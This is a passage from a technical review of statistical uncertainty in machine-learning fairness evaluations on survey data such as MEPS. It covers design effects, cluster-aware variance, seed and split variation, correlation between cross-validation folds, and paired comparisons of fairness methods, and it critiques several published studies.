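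A closer comparison comes from the NHIS. Karim and Hossain (2026), in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, calculated a design effect of 1.69 for the share of adults with high-impact chronic pain. The table shows what each value would do to the example's TPR gap of 0.10:

| Design effect | Basis | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Independent people with equal weights | 0.013 to 0.187 |
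| 1.5 | Assumption | −0.007 to 0.207 |
| 1.69 | Chronic pain, NHIS 2016 | −0.013 to 0.213 |
| 2.38 | Mean spending, MEPS average for 2007–2016 | −0.034 to 0.234 |
| 4.85 | Share insured, MEPS average for 2007–2016 | −0.092 to 0.292 |

The interval includes zero at any design effect above about 1.3.

Karim and Hossain split their 1.69 roughly into a factor of 1.40 for unequal weights and 1.20 for clustering. The weighting factor is 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. The clustering factor is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per cluster and ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike people in the same cluster are.

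Clustering probably matters less for a TPR on a 20% test set. If the example's 510 high users were spread evenly over 183 areas, there would be fewer than three per area. With the correlation of 0.012 that Karim and Hossain found for chronic pain, clustering would then add only 2% to the variance. The true increase is probably larger, since large cities contribute more people than small counties, but unequal weights probably matter more than clustering. MEPS weights start from NHIS weights, so 1.5 is a reasonable guess for a weighted TPR gap. It is probably too high for an unweighted gap, which only clustering affects.

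Wadekar and Reiter's results allow a rough check of the design effect. In the mental health survey, their design-based standard error for the TPR was 0.06. The simple formula gives 0.052 for the test set's roughly 82 positives, so the design effect was about 1.3. The same calculation for the drug survey gives about 3.6, but the published standard error is rounded to 0.02, so the design effect could be anywhere from 2.0 to 5.7.

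### AHRQ's rules for small groups

AHRQ's *Precision Standards Guidelines for Reporting MEPS-HC Descriptive Statistics* recommend publishing a percentage only if its denominator includes at least 60 respondents. Estimates get an asterisk if their *relative standard error*, the standard error divided by the estimate, is between 0.30 and 0.50. If it is above 0.50, the guidelines recommend withholding the estimate unless the upper end of its 95% interval is 10% or less.

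For a TPR, the 60 people must be high users, so a group in which 17% are high users needs about 350 people in the test set. Both groups in the example are well above that size. With a design effect of 1.5, the relative standard errors of their TPRs are 0.07 and 0.10.

These rules should apply to each group's rate and not to the gap between groups, because a gap of zero has an infinite relative standard error however precisely it is measured. Two rates can also pass the rules while the gap between them remains imprecise. With 60 high users in each group, TPRs near 0.50 and a design effect of 1.5, the confidence interval for the gap extends 0.22 on either side of the estimate.

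### Computing an interval that respects the design

AHRQ includes the variables needed for design-based standard errors in its annual files. VARSTR identifies the stratum and VARPSU the cluster within it, and PERWT15F is the person's weight for 2015. The usual method is *linearization*, which approximates the error in the gap as a sum of one contribution per person:

1. Compute the weighted TPRs, t_A and t_B, and the total weight of each group's high users, W_A and W_B.
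2. Give each high user in Group A the value w(y − t_A)/W_A, where w is the person's weight and y is 1 if the classifier finds them and 0 if not. Give each high user in Group B the value −w(y − t_B)/W_B, and everyone else 0.
3. Add up the values in each cluster to get its total, u.
4. In each stratum, take the k cluster totals and their mean ū, and compute k/(k − 1) × the sum of (u − ū)². Adding the results for all strata gives the variance of the gap.

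The interval is the weighted gap plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. With each person as a separate cluster, equal weights and a single stratum, it is almost exactly the Wald interval. Members of a household belong to the same cluster, so the calculation accounts for their similarity. It also accounts for local conditions that affect both groups. The effects of these conditions partly cancel because the two groups' values have opposite signs.

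People who are not high users stay in the calculation with a value of zero. Deleting them could remove entire clusters and give the wrong variance. IPUMS's *Analysis and Variance Estimation with MEPS* has code for Stata, SAS and SUDAAN that analyzes a subgroup while keeping the full sample design.

For statistics that are hard to linearize, researchers can resample whole clusters. They draw clusters with replacement within each stratum, keep all the people from the test set in those clusters, recompute the weighted gap, and repeat this a few thousand times. An ordinary bootstrap draws people one at a time, which breaks up the clusters.

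Drawing k clusters from a stratum that has k makes the variance too small by a factor of (k − 1)/k. With two clusters per stratum, as in NHANES, the standard error would be 29% too low. The usual correction is to draw k − 1 clusters and multiply their weights by k/(k − 1). A study that pools the benchmark's years, 2015 and 2016, can use VARSTR and VARPSU from the annual files. A study that pools years from before and after 2002 or 2019 also needs a separate variance file, AHRQ's *MEPS HC-036* (2026), because the variance structure changed then.

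### What MEPS experiments do with the design

AIF360 uses the weights but not the clusters. Its loader attaches PERWT15F to each row, and the tutorial notebook uses these weights to train its logistic regressions and random forests. The toolkit's metrics add up weights instead of counting people, so the notebook's disparities are estimates for the US population. But by default the loader drops VARSTR, VARPSU and the household identifiers, so users can't compute a design-based interval from the loaded data. They can set the loader to keep these columns, but must then remove them from the model's inputs.

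The AIF360 notebook also splits people at random, so members of one household can be in both the training and test sets. This could overstate how well a model performs on new households. Karim and Hossain compared random splits with splits that kept clusters whole in three national health surveys, and found that AUROC differed by less than 0.004. However, their clusters were mostly geographic, and they did not measure disparities. People in a MEPS household share an income and often an insurance plan, so they may be more alike than people in a geographic cluster. *svylearn* (2026) describes an R package that keeps clusters together when splitting survey data.

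Singh and Ramamurthy describe the MEPS data as nationally representative and explain that the weights add up to the US population, but they do not mention strata or clusters. *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Foregone Preventive Dental Care* left the weights out because the weighted and unweighted samples were similar. This similarity makes it less likely that weighting would change error rates much, but does not rule it out, and it provides no information about clustering.

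Oh and colleagues reviewed 16 methodological papers. One of them, Wieczorek (2023), used survey-aware splits and uncertainty estimates on MEPS, but to study prediction intervals rather than fairness. Oh and colleagues also point out that common Python libraries such as scikit-learn accept weights but have no built-in support for strata or clusters, which may help explain why fairness experiments ignore them.

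Applying survey weights to a disparity does not make its confidence interval valid for the population. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses a weighted gap between subgroups as its main fairness measure, but computes confidence intervals from 100 random splits of the same respondents. These intervals leave out the error from surveying these people and not others. In Wadekar and Reiter's two surveys, the reported variation of the weighted true positive rate over 50 random splits was 0.004 and 0.02, while the design-based standard errors were 0.02 and 0.06.

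### When to leave the weights out

When a study only compares fairness methods on the benchmark, there is a good case for leaving out the weights, because the results aren't meant to describe US patients and weighting reduces precision. With the NHIS factor of 1.40, 510 weighted high users provide about as much information as 364 unweighted ones.

The method that performs better in the sample may not perform better in the population, because a method can help some subgroups more than others and the weights determine how much each subgroup counts. In one of Oh and colleagues' experiments, models trained with and without weights both had an unweighted AUROC of 0.782. On weighted AUROC, the model trained with weights scored 0.830 and the other scored 0.809, although the intervals overlapped. When they repeated the comparison with cross-validation, the model trained with weights scored slightly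 lower, at 0.763 compared with 0.768.

An unweighted comparison still needs an interval that allows for clustering. Researchers can compute one by setting every weight to 1 in the steps above. In AIF360, they must do so before applying reweighing, because reweighing multiplies the existing weights by its own factors and resetting the weights afterwards would erase those factors.

Oh and colleagues recommend reporting both weighted and unweighted results, and consider the simpler analysis sufficient if the two agree. If the results differ, the choice depends on whether the study's claim is about the benchmark or the US population.

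## Variation from training runs and data splits

The intervals so far treat the classifier as fixed, so they leave out variation from training. Many fairness papers report the standard deviation over several training runs to capture this variation. The meaning of this standard deviation depends on what changed between runs, and it can be far smaller than the test-sampling error.

### Three experiments, three error bars

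| Experiment | What the error bar measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resample the test people, keep one model | Test-sampling error | All training variation |
| Change only the seed, keep the data | Variation from random choices during training | Test-sampling error and the choice of training people |
| Draw new training and test people | All of these together | Nothing, if the draws are independent |

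The third experiment needs new data, which researchers rarely have. They usually re-split the same dataset instead, so the same people appear in many of the splits and the results vary less than they would with independent samples.

With independent draws, the two kinds of variance add up:

variance of the measured gap = test-sampling variance + variance of the true gap between trained models

Here a model's true gap is the one it would have in the whole population. The TPR gap in the invented example has a test-sampling standard error of 0.044. The next table adds different amounts of training variation:

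| Standard deviation of the true gap between models | Standard error, one model | Standard error, average of ten models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.047 |

More training runs can't make up for a small test set. Averaging the results of ten models divides the training variance by ten but hardly changes the test-sampling variance, because all ten are tested on the same people.

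The spread over seeds on one test set can overstate the second term in the formula. Suppose that 10% of the high users in each group are borderline cases, and that each run identifies each one with probability one half, independently of the others. All the models then have the same true gap, but the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.014 over runs. The test-sampling variance already includes this effect, so adding the whole seed spread to it would count part of the variation twice.

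### Seed-only error bars

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, developed a fairness method for neural networks. It retrains the last layers on averages of the network's internal representations of two people who have the same label but belong to different groups. To check its stability, they trained it five times with different seeds on one fixed split:

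| Run | Accuracy | Ratio of selection rates | TPR difference + FPR difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.817 | 0.918 | −0.041 |
| 2 | 0.817 | 0.931 | −0.048 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 0.928 | −0.056 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.921 | −0.051 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.917 | −0.049 |
| Mean | 0.814 | 0.923 | −0.049 |
| Standard deviation | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The published table is headed MEPS, but according to the text the results are for Adult. Adult is more likely, because the mean accuracy of 0.814 is below the 0.83 that labeling nobody a high user would achieve on MEPS. It is also below every other MEPS accuracy in the paper, the lowest of which is 0.826. On Adult, where about a quarter of people have high incomes, 0.814 is ordinary for a fairness method.

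The spread across seeds is much smaller than the test-sampling error on both datasets. The MEPS test set had 3,168 people, about the same as the invented example, so the standard error of the summed gap would be about 0.044. The Adult test set had 9,102 people. About a third of Adult is women, and about 11% of those women have high incomes, so the test set has roughly 340 high-earning women. If the model correctly identifies half of the high earners of each sex, the standard error is about 0.03.

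With test-sampling error included, the 95% interval is about −0.11 to 0.01 for Adult and −0.14 to 0.04 for MEPS, and both intervals include zero. A 95% interval from the five runs alone goes from −0.056 to −0.042, which looks like clear evidence of a disparity because it excludes zero.

Du and colleagues conclude that their method is relatively consistent across runs. This is true for different seeds on this split, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.016.

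### Data order in neural networks

A seed controls several random choices. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) separated two of them for neural networks: the starting weights and the order of the training data. A network learns from small batches of examples, and the examples are usually reshuffled for each *epoch*, or pass through the data.

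Researchers trained a small network on 2018 census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The dataset has 195,665 people, and the same 20% were held out for testing in every run. They trained the network 50 times with different starting weights, 50 times with different data orders, and 50 times with both changed, each time for 300 epochs. They measured fairness between men and women as the average of the absolute gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

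Changing only the data order produced as much spread as changing both. Changing only the starting weights produced far less. They also followed the fairness measure from epoch 100 to epoch 300 and calculated how strongly it was correlated between pairs of runs:

| Task or measure | Same data order, different starting weights | Same starting weights, different data order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
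| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling in photographs | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Income, TPR gap only | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Income, selection-rate gap | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Two networks with different starting weights thus became fairer and less fair at almost the same times if they saw the data in the same order. Randomly switching off 30% of the network's units during training, a technique called dropout, lowered the correlation to 0.80, but data order still had the most influence on fairness.

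The most recent training batches have the most influence on a network's fairness score. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks from different runs and trained each for one more epoch with the data in the same order, and their fairness scores became much closer. Predictions were least stable for high-earning women, the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income. The share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group. Overall performance barely changed, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy would miss this instability. The fairness score kept fluctuating even in a run extended to 3,000 epochs.

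Because the order of the training data changes every epoch, Ganesh and colleagues suggest using the epochs of one run in place of many runs to save compute. They compared 200 runs with 200 epochs of a single run, and the two cumulative distributions of fairness scores differed by at most 0.07 (p = 0.71). They wrongly describe this p-value as the probability that the distributions are the same. With two samples of 200, the test would normally detect only differences larger than about 0.14. Using epochs in place of runs therefore looks reasonable for this network, but someone doing so with another network should first compare the results with a few full runs.

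These results apply to networks trained in batches. A regularized logistic regression has a single best solution, so data order hardly matters if training runs to convergence. The experiment tested every network on the same people, so it can't measure the error from sampling the test set.

### Retraining on resampled data

Training on a different sample of people can change a model's predictions even when the algorithm makes no random choices. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by drawing 101 bootstrap samples from a training set, training a model on each, and applying all 101 models to the same test set. They repeated the procedure for ten train-test splits.

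For each test person they calculated *self-consistency*, the probability that two of the models agree. If B₁ of B models predict a positive label and B₀ predict a negative one,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18.

On COMPAS, about half of the test people had a self-consistency below 0.7 with random forests, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5. Their predictions depended almost entirely on which training sample the model happened to get. On Adult, most people were above 0.9, but men's predictions were less consistent than women's. (A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct people in the original, so the models may differ somewhat more than models trained on full-size fresh samples.)

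Group rates vary less than individual predictions because many of the individual changes cancel out. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the false positive rate averaged 14.7% for non-White defendants and 12.6% for White defendants, each with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points over the ten splits. The gap was 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Each split's result is an average over 101 models, so most of this spread must come from the split, not from resampling within it. A study with one model and one split could easily have found a gap of zero or 4 points.

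Cooper and colleagues conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once one accounts for this arbitrariness, even without a fairness method. The evidence for the arbitrariness is stronger than the evidence for fairness, for three reasons:

- Their baseline is the gap between average group rates, so a model that favors one group can cancel one that favors the other. Anyone who deploys a single model gets that model's gap and not the average.
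- Their proposed classifier combines many models and makes no prediction for people with low self-consistency. On COMPAS with random forests, a threshold of 0.75 would exclude almost half of the test people, so the remaining disparity describes an easier group.
- The published error rates seem to have the wrong denominator. On Adult, the false negative rates, the shares of actual positives that the model misses, are 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, which would mean that a random forest finds about 95% of high-earning women. The figures make more sense as shares of all women and all men. Given how many people of each sex have high incomes, the model would then miss nearly half of high-earning women and a little over a third of high-earning men, which reverses the direction of the gap.

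They also warn against choosing between a handful of models by cross-validation, which can give unstable estimates when predictions vary this much.

### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

K-fold cross-validation splits the data into K parts, called folds, and gives one result for each. Researchers often estimate the standard error of the mean result by dividing the standard deviation S of the K results by √K. This formula is right for independent results, but results from different folds are not independent. In 10-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people, and each person's data is used to test one model and train the other nine.

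Let σ² be the variance of one fold's result and ρ the correlation between the results of two folds. The variance of the mean is

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

The usual calculation goes wrong twice when ρ is positive. It leaves out the term with ρ, and it also starts from too small a number. Errors shared by all the folds do not show up as differences between them, so S² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). Correcting both problems gives

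corrected variance of the mean = S² × (1/K + ρ / (1 − ρ))

A single round of cross-validation isn't enough to estimate ρ. Nadeau and Bengio proposed the approximation ρ = 1/K, which makes the last term 1/(K − 1), the ratio of the test set's size to the training set's. With ten folds, the corrected standard error is √(1/10 + 1/9) S ≈ 0.46S, which is 45% larger than the uncorrected 0.32S.

Suppose a researcher divides a panel of 15,000 people into five folds of 3,000, each like the test set in the invented example. If ρ is 1/5, the TPR gap will have a standard deviation of about 0.040 across the folds. The usual standard error is 0.018, and the corrected one is 0.027.

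The correction is larger for repeated random splits, where ρ is approximately the share of people in the test set. With 25 splits into 80% for training and 20% for testing, the corrected standard error is √(1/25 + 1/4) = 0.54 times S, compared with 0.20 times S without the correction. Adding more splits cannot reduce the corrected standard error below half of S, because every split draws on the same people.

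### The effective confusion matrix

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, apply the correction to the counts instead of to the standard deviation. For each group they add up the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives over all the folds, then shrink the totals:

effective counts = total counts / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ten folds and ρ = 1/10, the divisor is 1.9, so 1,000 tested people count as 526 independent ones. In the five-fold example, 15,000 people count as 8,333, and the standard error of the TPR gap is again 0.027. A Dirichlet-multinomial model with a flat prior then converts the effective counts into a joint posterior for accuracy and any disparity.

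One experiment repeated 10-fold cross-validation on German Credit 10,000 times with different assignments of people to folds, and the true positive rate (TPR) gap varied more than accuracy. The variation also depended on the fairness method and was largest for Hardt and colleagues' postprocessing method, which changes some predicted labels at random.

A single ρ for all methods therefore seemed unrealistic. Barrainkua and colleagues instead estimate each method's ρ by comparing its variance with that of a reference, a support vector machine (SVM), for which they accept the value 1/K. A method with twice the reference's variance gets twice the divisor. (The paper prints the variance ratio upside down, which would give noisier methods narrower intervals, but its results fit the correct version.)

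For each estimate of ρ they constructed a region with 95% of the posterior probability from one cross-validation run, and counted how many of the 10,000 results fell inside it:

| Method | ρ = 1/10 | ρ between 0 and 1/10 | ρ estimated for each method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SVM | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Logistic regression + postprocessing | 90.3% | 82.1% | 99.0% |
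| SVM + postprocessing | 94.1% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Linear SVM + postprocessing | 92.9% | 86.9% | 99.99% |

All 10,000 results come from the same 1,000 people, so the percentages do not measure coverage in the usual sense. Because a region should also allow for the variation from sampling different people, a good one should contain nearly all of these results. The low percentages for postprocessing are therefore strong evidence that the standard values of ρ are too small for that method, but the high percentages do not show that the other regions are wide enough.

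Barrainkua and colleagues' probabilities for comparisons between methods are less convincing. In one comparison, an SVM with postprocessing had higher accuracy than its linear version (0.71 against 0.61) and a smaller TPR gap (0.11 against 0.15). Their framework gives the linear version a 32% chance of being better on both measures and the first version only 14%. But an accuracy difference of 0.10 is roughly three standard errors even with the reduced counts, so the linear version should have about a 1% chance or less of being more accurate, and no greater chance of being better on both measures.

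### An evaluation that found little variation

In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) compared 18 variants of 13 fairness methods and tested their stability on ten random splits of Adult, with two thirds of the data used for training. Nearly all the methods had low variance in both accuracy and fairness. The clearest exception was again Hardt and colleagues' postprocessing, whose precision varied considerably. The low variance of the other methods contrasts with the instability on German Credit and with the notable changes between splits that Friedler and colleagues reported for several fairness methods.

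Sample size is part of the explanation. A third of Adult is about 15,000 people, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.023 for the TPR gap between men and women, about half the standard error in the invented example. The test sets also overlap because each is a third of the same dataset, so the standard deviation over splits would be only about 0.019 even if training variation were negligible.

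How much such a spread matters also depends on the size of the differences between methods. In Islam and colleagues' cross-validation results for Adult, the ratio of selection rates ranges from 0.21 to 0.99 across methods. A standard deviation of 0.02 is small compared with that range, but it is as large as the difference between two methods with TPR gaps of 0.03 and 0.05.

The paper also reports similar results on its other datasets, including German Credit. Sample size cannot explain low variance on German Credit, because a third of that dataset is only 333 people and the standard error of a TPR gap by sex would be around 0.05. "Low variance" in this evaluation most likely means low compared with the full range of the metrics, not low enough to distinguish similar methods.

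Repeated splits can also mix several sources of variation. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, split MEPS Panel 21 and other datasets 50 times, with 75% for training, and retrained the models from new random states each time. Disparities in the models' predictions tended to vary more than disparities in the training labels, which they attribute to the random states. But they measured the prediction disparities on the test set, which is a third the size of the training set. When both sets are random parts of one dataset, this difference in size alone makes the spread of a selection-rate gap about three times as large on the test set, if the rates are similar. Isolating the effect of the random states would require changing them while keeping the split fixed.

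### How many seeds a comparison needs

The best recent data on this question come from speech recognition, which differs greatly from survey data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech model on 460 hours of recorded English. They repeated the training with six seeds and measured the *word error rate*, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, for different groups of speakers.

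The error rate for Black speakers, the highest of any group, differed by up to 4.68 percentage points across the six runs. A 95% bootstrap interval for one run was 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues describe the training variation as 2.7 times as wide, but this compares a range over six runs with a 95% interval. Converting both to standard deviations gives a ratio of about four.

Enlarging a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates nine times narrower. However, the standard deviation over seeds barely changed, falling from 1.27 to 1.22.

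They used this spread to calculate how many seeds each of two systems needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level. Their figures match the standard formula

seeds per system ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation over seeds / d)²

| Grouping of speakers | Standard deviation of the error-rate ratio | Seeds for d = 0.5 | Seeds for d = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnicity | 0.278 | 5 | 2 |
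| Gender | 0.193 | 3 | 1 |
| Accent | 1.219 | 94 | 24 |

Ginjala and colleagues consider these numbers accurate only to an order of magnitude, since six runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For the ethnicity comparison with d = 0.5, a 95% interval for the standard deviation gives a requirement of between 2 and 30 seeds. The number of seeds needed also depends on the training data. With 960 hours of more varied speech, one seed was enough for that comparison.

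The formula works for any measure, but it accounts only for variation from training. Given the spread across Du and colleagues' five runs, two seeds per method would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02 in the summed TPR and FPR gaps. That difference would hold for their test set, but a new sample of people could reverse it.

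## How small samples hide or create differences between fairness methods

Most fairness papers compare several methods and name the fairest. A small test set can hide a real improvement or make one of several equally fair methods look fairer than the others.

### Comparing two methods on the same people

Suppose a researcher applies a fairness method to the classifier in the invented example and tests the result on the same 3,000 people. The original classifier finds 150 of 300 high users in Group A and 84 of 210 in Group B. The adjusted classifier finds 148 and 91, so the TPR gap falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

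Each gap has a standard error of about 0.045. If the two gaps came from separate samples, the change of 0.04 would have a standard error of √(0.044² + 0.045²) = 0.063. But they come from the same people, so they share much of their sampling error. For example, if Group B happens to contain many high users who are hard to recognize, both classifiers will miss most of them.

A *paired comparison* makes use of this by looking at the people on whom the classifiers disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of the high users in each group:

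| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High users | 300 | 210 |
| Only the adjusted classifier finds them | 14 | 14 |
| Only the original classifier finds them | 16 | 7 |
| The classifiers agree | 270 | 189 |
| Change in TPR | −0.007 | +0.033 |

Score a high user 1 if only the adjusted classifier finds them, −1 if only the original does, and 0 if the classifiers agree. The average score in a group is the change in its TPR. If the classifiers disagree on a share q of the group's P high users and the TPR changes by c, then

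variance of the change in TPR = (q − c²) / P

Adding the variances of the two groups and taking the square root gives a paired standard error of 0.028, less than half the unpaired value of 0.063. The 95% interval for the reduction in the gap runs from −0.016 to 0.096 with pairing and from −0.084 to 0.164 without it, so neither analysis detects an improvement. The paired analysis would detect a reduction of 0.056, but the unpaired analysis would not detect one smaller than 0.124, even the complete removal of a gap of 0.10.

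The benefit of pairing depends on how often the classifiers agree:

| Share of high users on whom the classifiers disagree | Standard error of the change | 95% interval for a reduction of 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.079 |
| 10% | 0.028 | −0.016 to 0.096 |
| 20% | 0.040 | −0.039 to 0.119 |
| About 50% (unrelated predictions) | 0.063 | −0.084 to 0.164 |

A method that makes small adjustments is easier to evaluate than one that changes many predictions. Postprocessing that changes labels at random is harder to evaluate because the random changes add disagreement without affecting the true gap.

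For measures without a simple formula, researchers can bootstrap the difference between two classifiers' disparities by computing both disparities on the same resample of people each time. This requires both classifiers' predictions for each person, which published tables of rates do not contain.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

A common shortcut is to compute a separate interval for each method and check whether the two overlap. In the example, the interval for the gap is 0.013 to 0.187 for the original classifier and −0.028 to 0.148 for the adjusted one. Two 95% intervals separate only if the estimates differ by more than 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. That threshold is 0.175 here, three times the change required by the paired test. Separate intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference, but an overlap provides little evidence for or against one.

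The same two intervals can lead to another mistake. The change in disparity between the two classifiers is not significant, but a paper could report that the method turned a significant disparity into an insignificant one, because the original classifier's interval excludes zero and the adjusted classifier's includes it.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) compares a baseline with a fairness method on several legal articles, using the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. The bootstrap intervals overlap for every article, and the paper concludes from this that the method made no detectable difference. On Article 5, the gap between ethnic groups fell from 0.178 (interval 0.085 to 0.293) to 0.123 (0.045 to 0.256). Whether that fall is significant depends on the correlation between the errors of the two estimates, which can't be calculated from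 the published intervals. If the correlation is 0.8, as in the invented example, the fall is about 1.6 standard errors. If it is 0.9, the fall is 2.3 and would count as significant.

Overlapping confidence intervals may hide a real change in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems. Its test set includes only 42 people of unknown gender, and the published rates imply that 18 are actual positives and 24 are actual negatives. A fairness method called GetFair raised the number of false positives in this group from 3 to 10. The intervals for the two false positive rates, 0.00 to 0.27 and 0.22 to 0.62, overlap slightly. But an exact paired test gives p = 0.016 if seven people became false positives and nobody stopped being one, and p = 0.04 if eight became false positives and one stopped. The group's true positive rate rose from 0.667 to 0.722, which is a net change of only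 one person.

### Picking the fairest of several methods

Suppose ten methods all have a true TPR gap of 0.10, and each measured gap has an independent error of 0.03. The lowest of the ten measured gaps averages 0.054, so the "best" method seems to have just over half the disparity of a typical one. In 39% of such comparisons, at least one method has a measured gap below 0.05.

Independent errors would arise if ten papers each tested one method on their own sample. When one study tests all ten on the same people, the errors partly move together and only the remainder affects the ranking. With the 10% disagreement assumed above, that remainder is about 0.020 per method:

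| Number of equally fair methods | Average lowest gap, independent errors of 0.03 | Average lowest gap, same 3,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.055 |

Testing the winner on a fresh test set removes the selection bias, so its measured gap averages 0.10 again, because the new people's data were not used to choose it. But the new estimate still has a standard error of 0.044 if the set is as small as the first, and retesting does not make the winner any fairer. To show that the winner beats the original classifier, a researcher must test both on the new people. The correction works only once, because choosing again based on the new results brings the bias back.

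Fresh test data is easier to get for MEPS than for most benchmarks because AHRQ has continued to survey new panels. If all the published experiments used Panels 19 to 21, nobody has tuned methods on the people in later panels. However, a later panel covers a different period, so a change in the result could reflect a change in the population.

Choosing the best of many runs also favors methods whose results vary more. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) studies the practice of retraining a model many times and keeping a version with a small disparity. On one dataset, ordinary random forests had an average selection-rate disparity of 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.013 over retrainings. Forests trained with Fairlearn's fairness constraint were slightly worse on average, at 0.066, but their standard deviation was 0.037. If the results are roughly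 normal, the best of 20 constrained forests would have a disparity close to zero, compared with 0.036 for the best of 20 ordinary forests. The search finds a fairer model if the spread reflects real differences between the trained models, but if it reflects measurement error, the advantage will disappear on new people.

On another dataset, the constrained forests averaged 0.164 (standard deviation 0.067) and the ordinary ones averaged 0.192 (standard deviation 0.052). If a study trained only one of each, the ordinary forest would appear fairer about 37% of the time.

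### Tuned settings and fairness–accuracy frontiers

Many fairness methods have a setting, or hyperparameter, that trades accuracy for fairness. Researchers try many values and plot each resulting model's accuracy against its disparity. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the models that no other model beats on one measure without losing on the other. Researchers draw it by picking the model with the lowest disparity at each level of accuracy. If they pick using test results, the frontier includes models that scored well by chance and looks better than it should.

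This matters most when methods are tried with different numbers of settings. Suppose one method has 50 settings and another has one, and all 51 models are equally accurate with a true gap of 0.10. If all are tested on the same 3,000 people, the smallest measured gap for the first method would average 0.055, while the measured gap for the second would average 0.10. Giving every method the same number of settings makes the comparison more even, although the whole frontier still looks better than the models' true performance.

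The standard remedy is to choose settings on validation data and report the chosen models' results on test data. Even then, sampling error in the validation set affects what the method learns. Suppose a postprocessing method adjusts group thresholds until the TPRs are exactly equal on a validation set like the invented example. The true gap will still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.045, because the thresholds fit that particular sample. Measuring the gap on another 3,000 people adds a similar error, so the average absolute gap in the test set is about 0.05.

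### One thousand models on MEPS

Cruz and Hardt claim that taking the most accurate model and setting a different decision threshold for each group can match or beat every other fairness method they tested. They first corrected two problems in earlier comparisons, neither related to sample size. Researchers had often compared postprocessing that enforces exactly equal error rates with methods that allow some inequality, and they had compared methods built on models of different accuracy.

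To put models on an equal footing, Cruz and Hardt used *unprocessing*, which resets a model's group thresholds to maximize accuracy and ignores fairness. This reveals how good the model's underlying risk scores are. Their MEPS experiment had five steps:

1. They pooled Panels 19 and 20, shuffled the people, and used 23,380 for training and 10,020 for validation. They kept the 15,675 people of Panel 21 for testing.
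2. They trained 1,000 models, from 20 algorithms with 50 random hyperparameter settings each. The algorithms combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods or none.
3. They unprocessed every model on the validation data and kept the most accurate one.
4. They set new group thresholds for that model on the validation data, once for each permitted level of disparity.
5. They measured accuracy and the largest TPR or FPR gap among the three racial groups on the test data, with 95% bootstrap intervals.

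No model clearly beat the postprocessed one. Cruz and Hardt found the same on five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, and describe the postprocessed model as dominating or matching the others within the 95% intervals.

It is easier for one method to "match" another when intervals are wide, and the MEPS intervals were the widest of all the datasets tested. The census test sets had roughly 120,000 to 460,000 people, so intervals on MEPS would be about three to five times as wide, other things equal. With the invented example's proportions, the interval for a TPR gap on Panel 21 is plus or minus 0.038. A rival method that was equally accurate and truly 0.03 fairer would usually fall inside that interval and count as a match. MEPS is therefore weaker evidence for the claim than the census data.

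Selection, however, favored the rival models over the postprocessed one. Cruz and Hardt chose the postprocessed model without looking at the test data, but they plotted all 1,000 rivals on the test data, where the best-looking ones did well partly by chance. Even so, none of them stood out, which is reasonable evidence against a *large* advantage on MEPS.

Cruz and Hardt also note that, in theory, postprocessing is close to optimal if the risk scores are close to the best possible predictions from the available data. A model trained on 23,380 people may be further from that ideal than one trained on a million. Postprocessing is therefore most likely to fall short on small datasets, where experiments are also least likely to detect the shortfall.

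A paired analysis would compare the models more precisely. If each competing model disagreed with the postprocessed model on 10% of high users, the confidence interval for the difference between their gaps would be ±0.024 instead of ±0.038. The published metrics and bootstrap percentiles for each model are not enough for this analysis, but the code is public, so the experiment could be rerun. The MEPS experiment took 31 hours of processor time, compared with 10,528 for the main census experiment.

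### Nine datasets with 100 splits each

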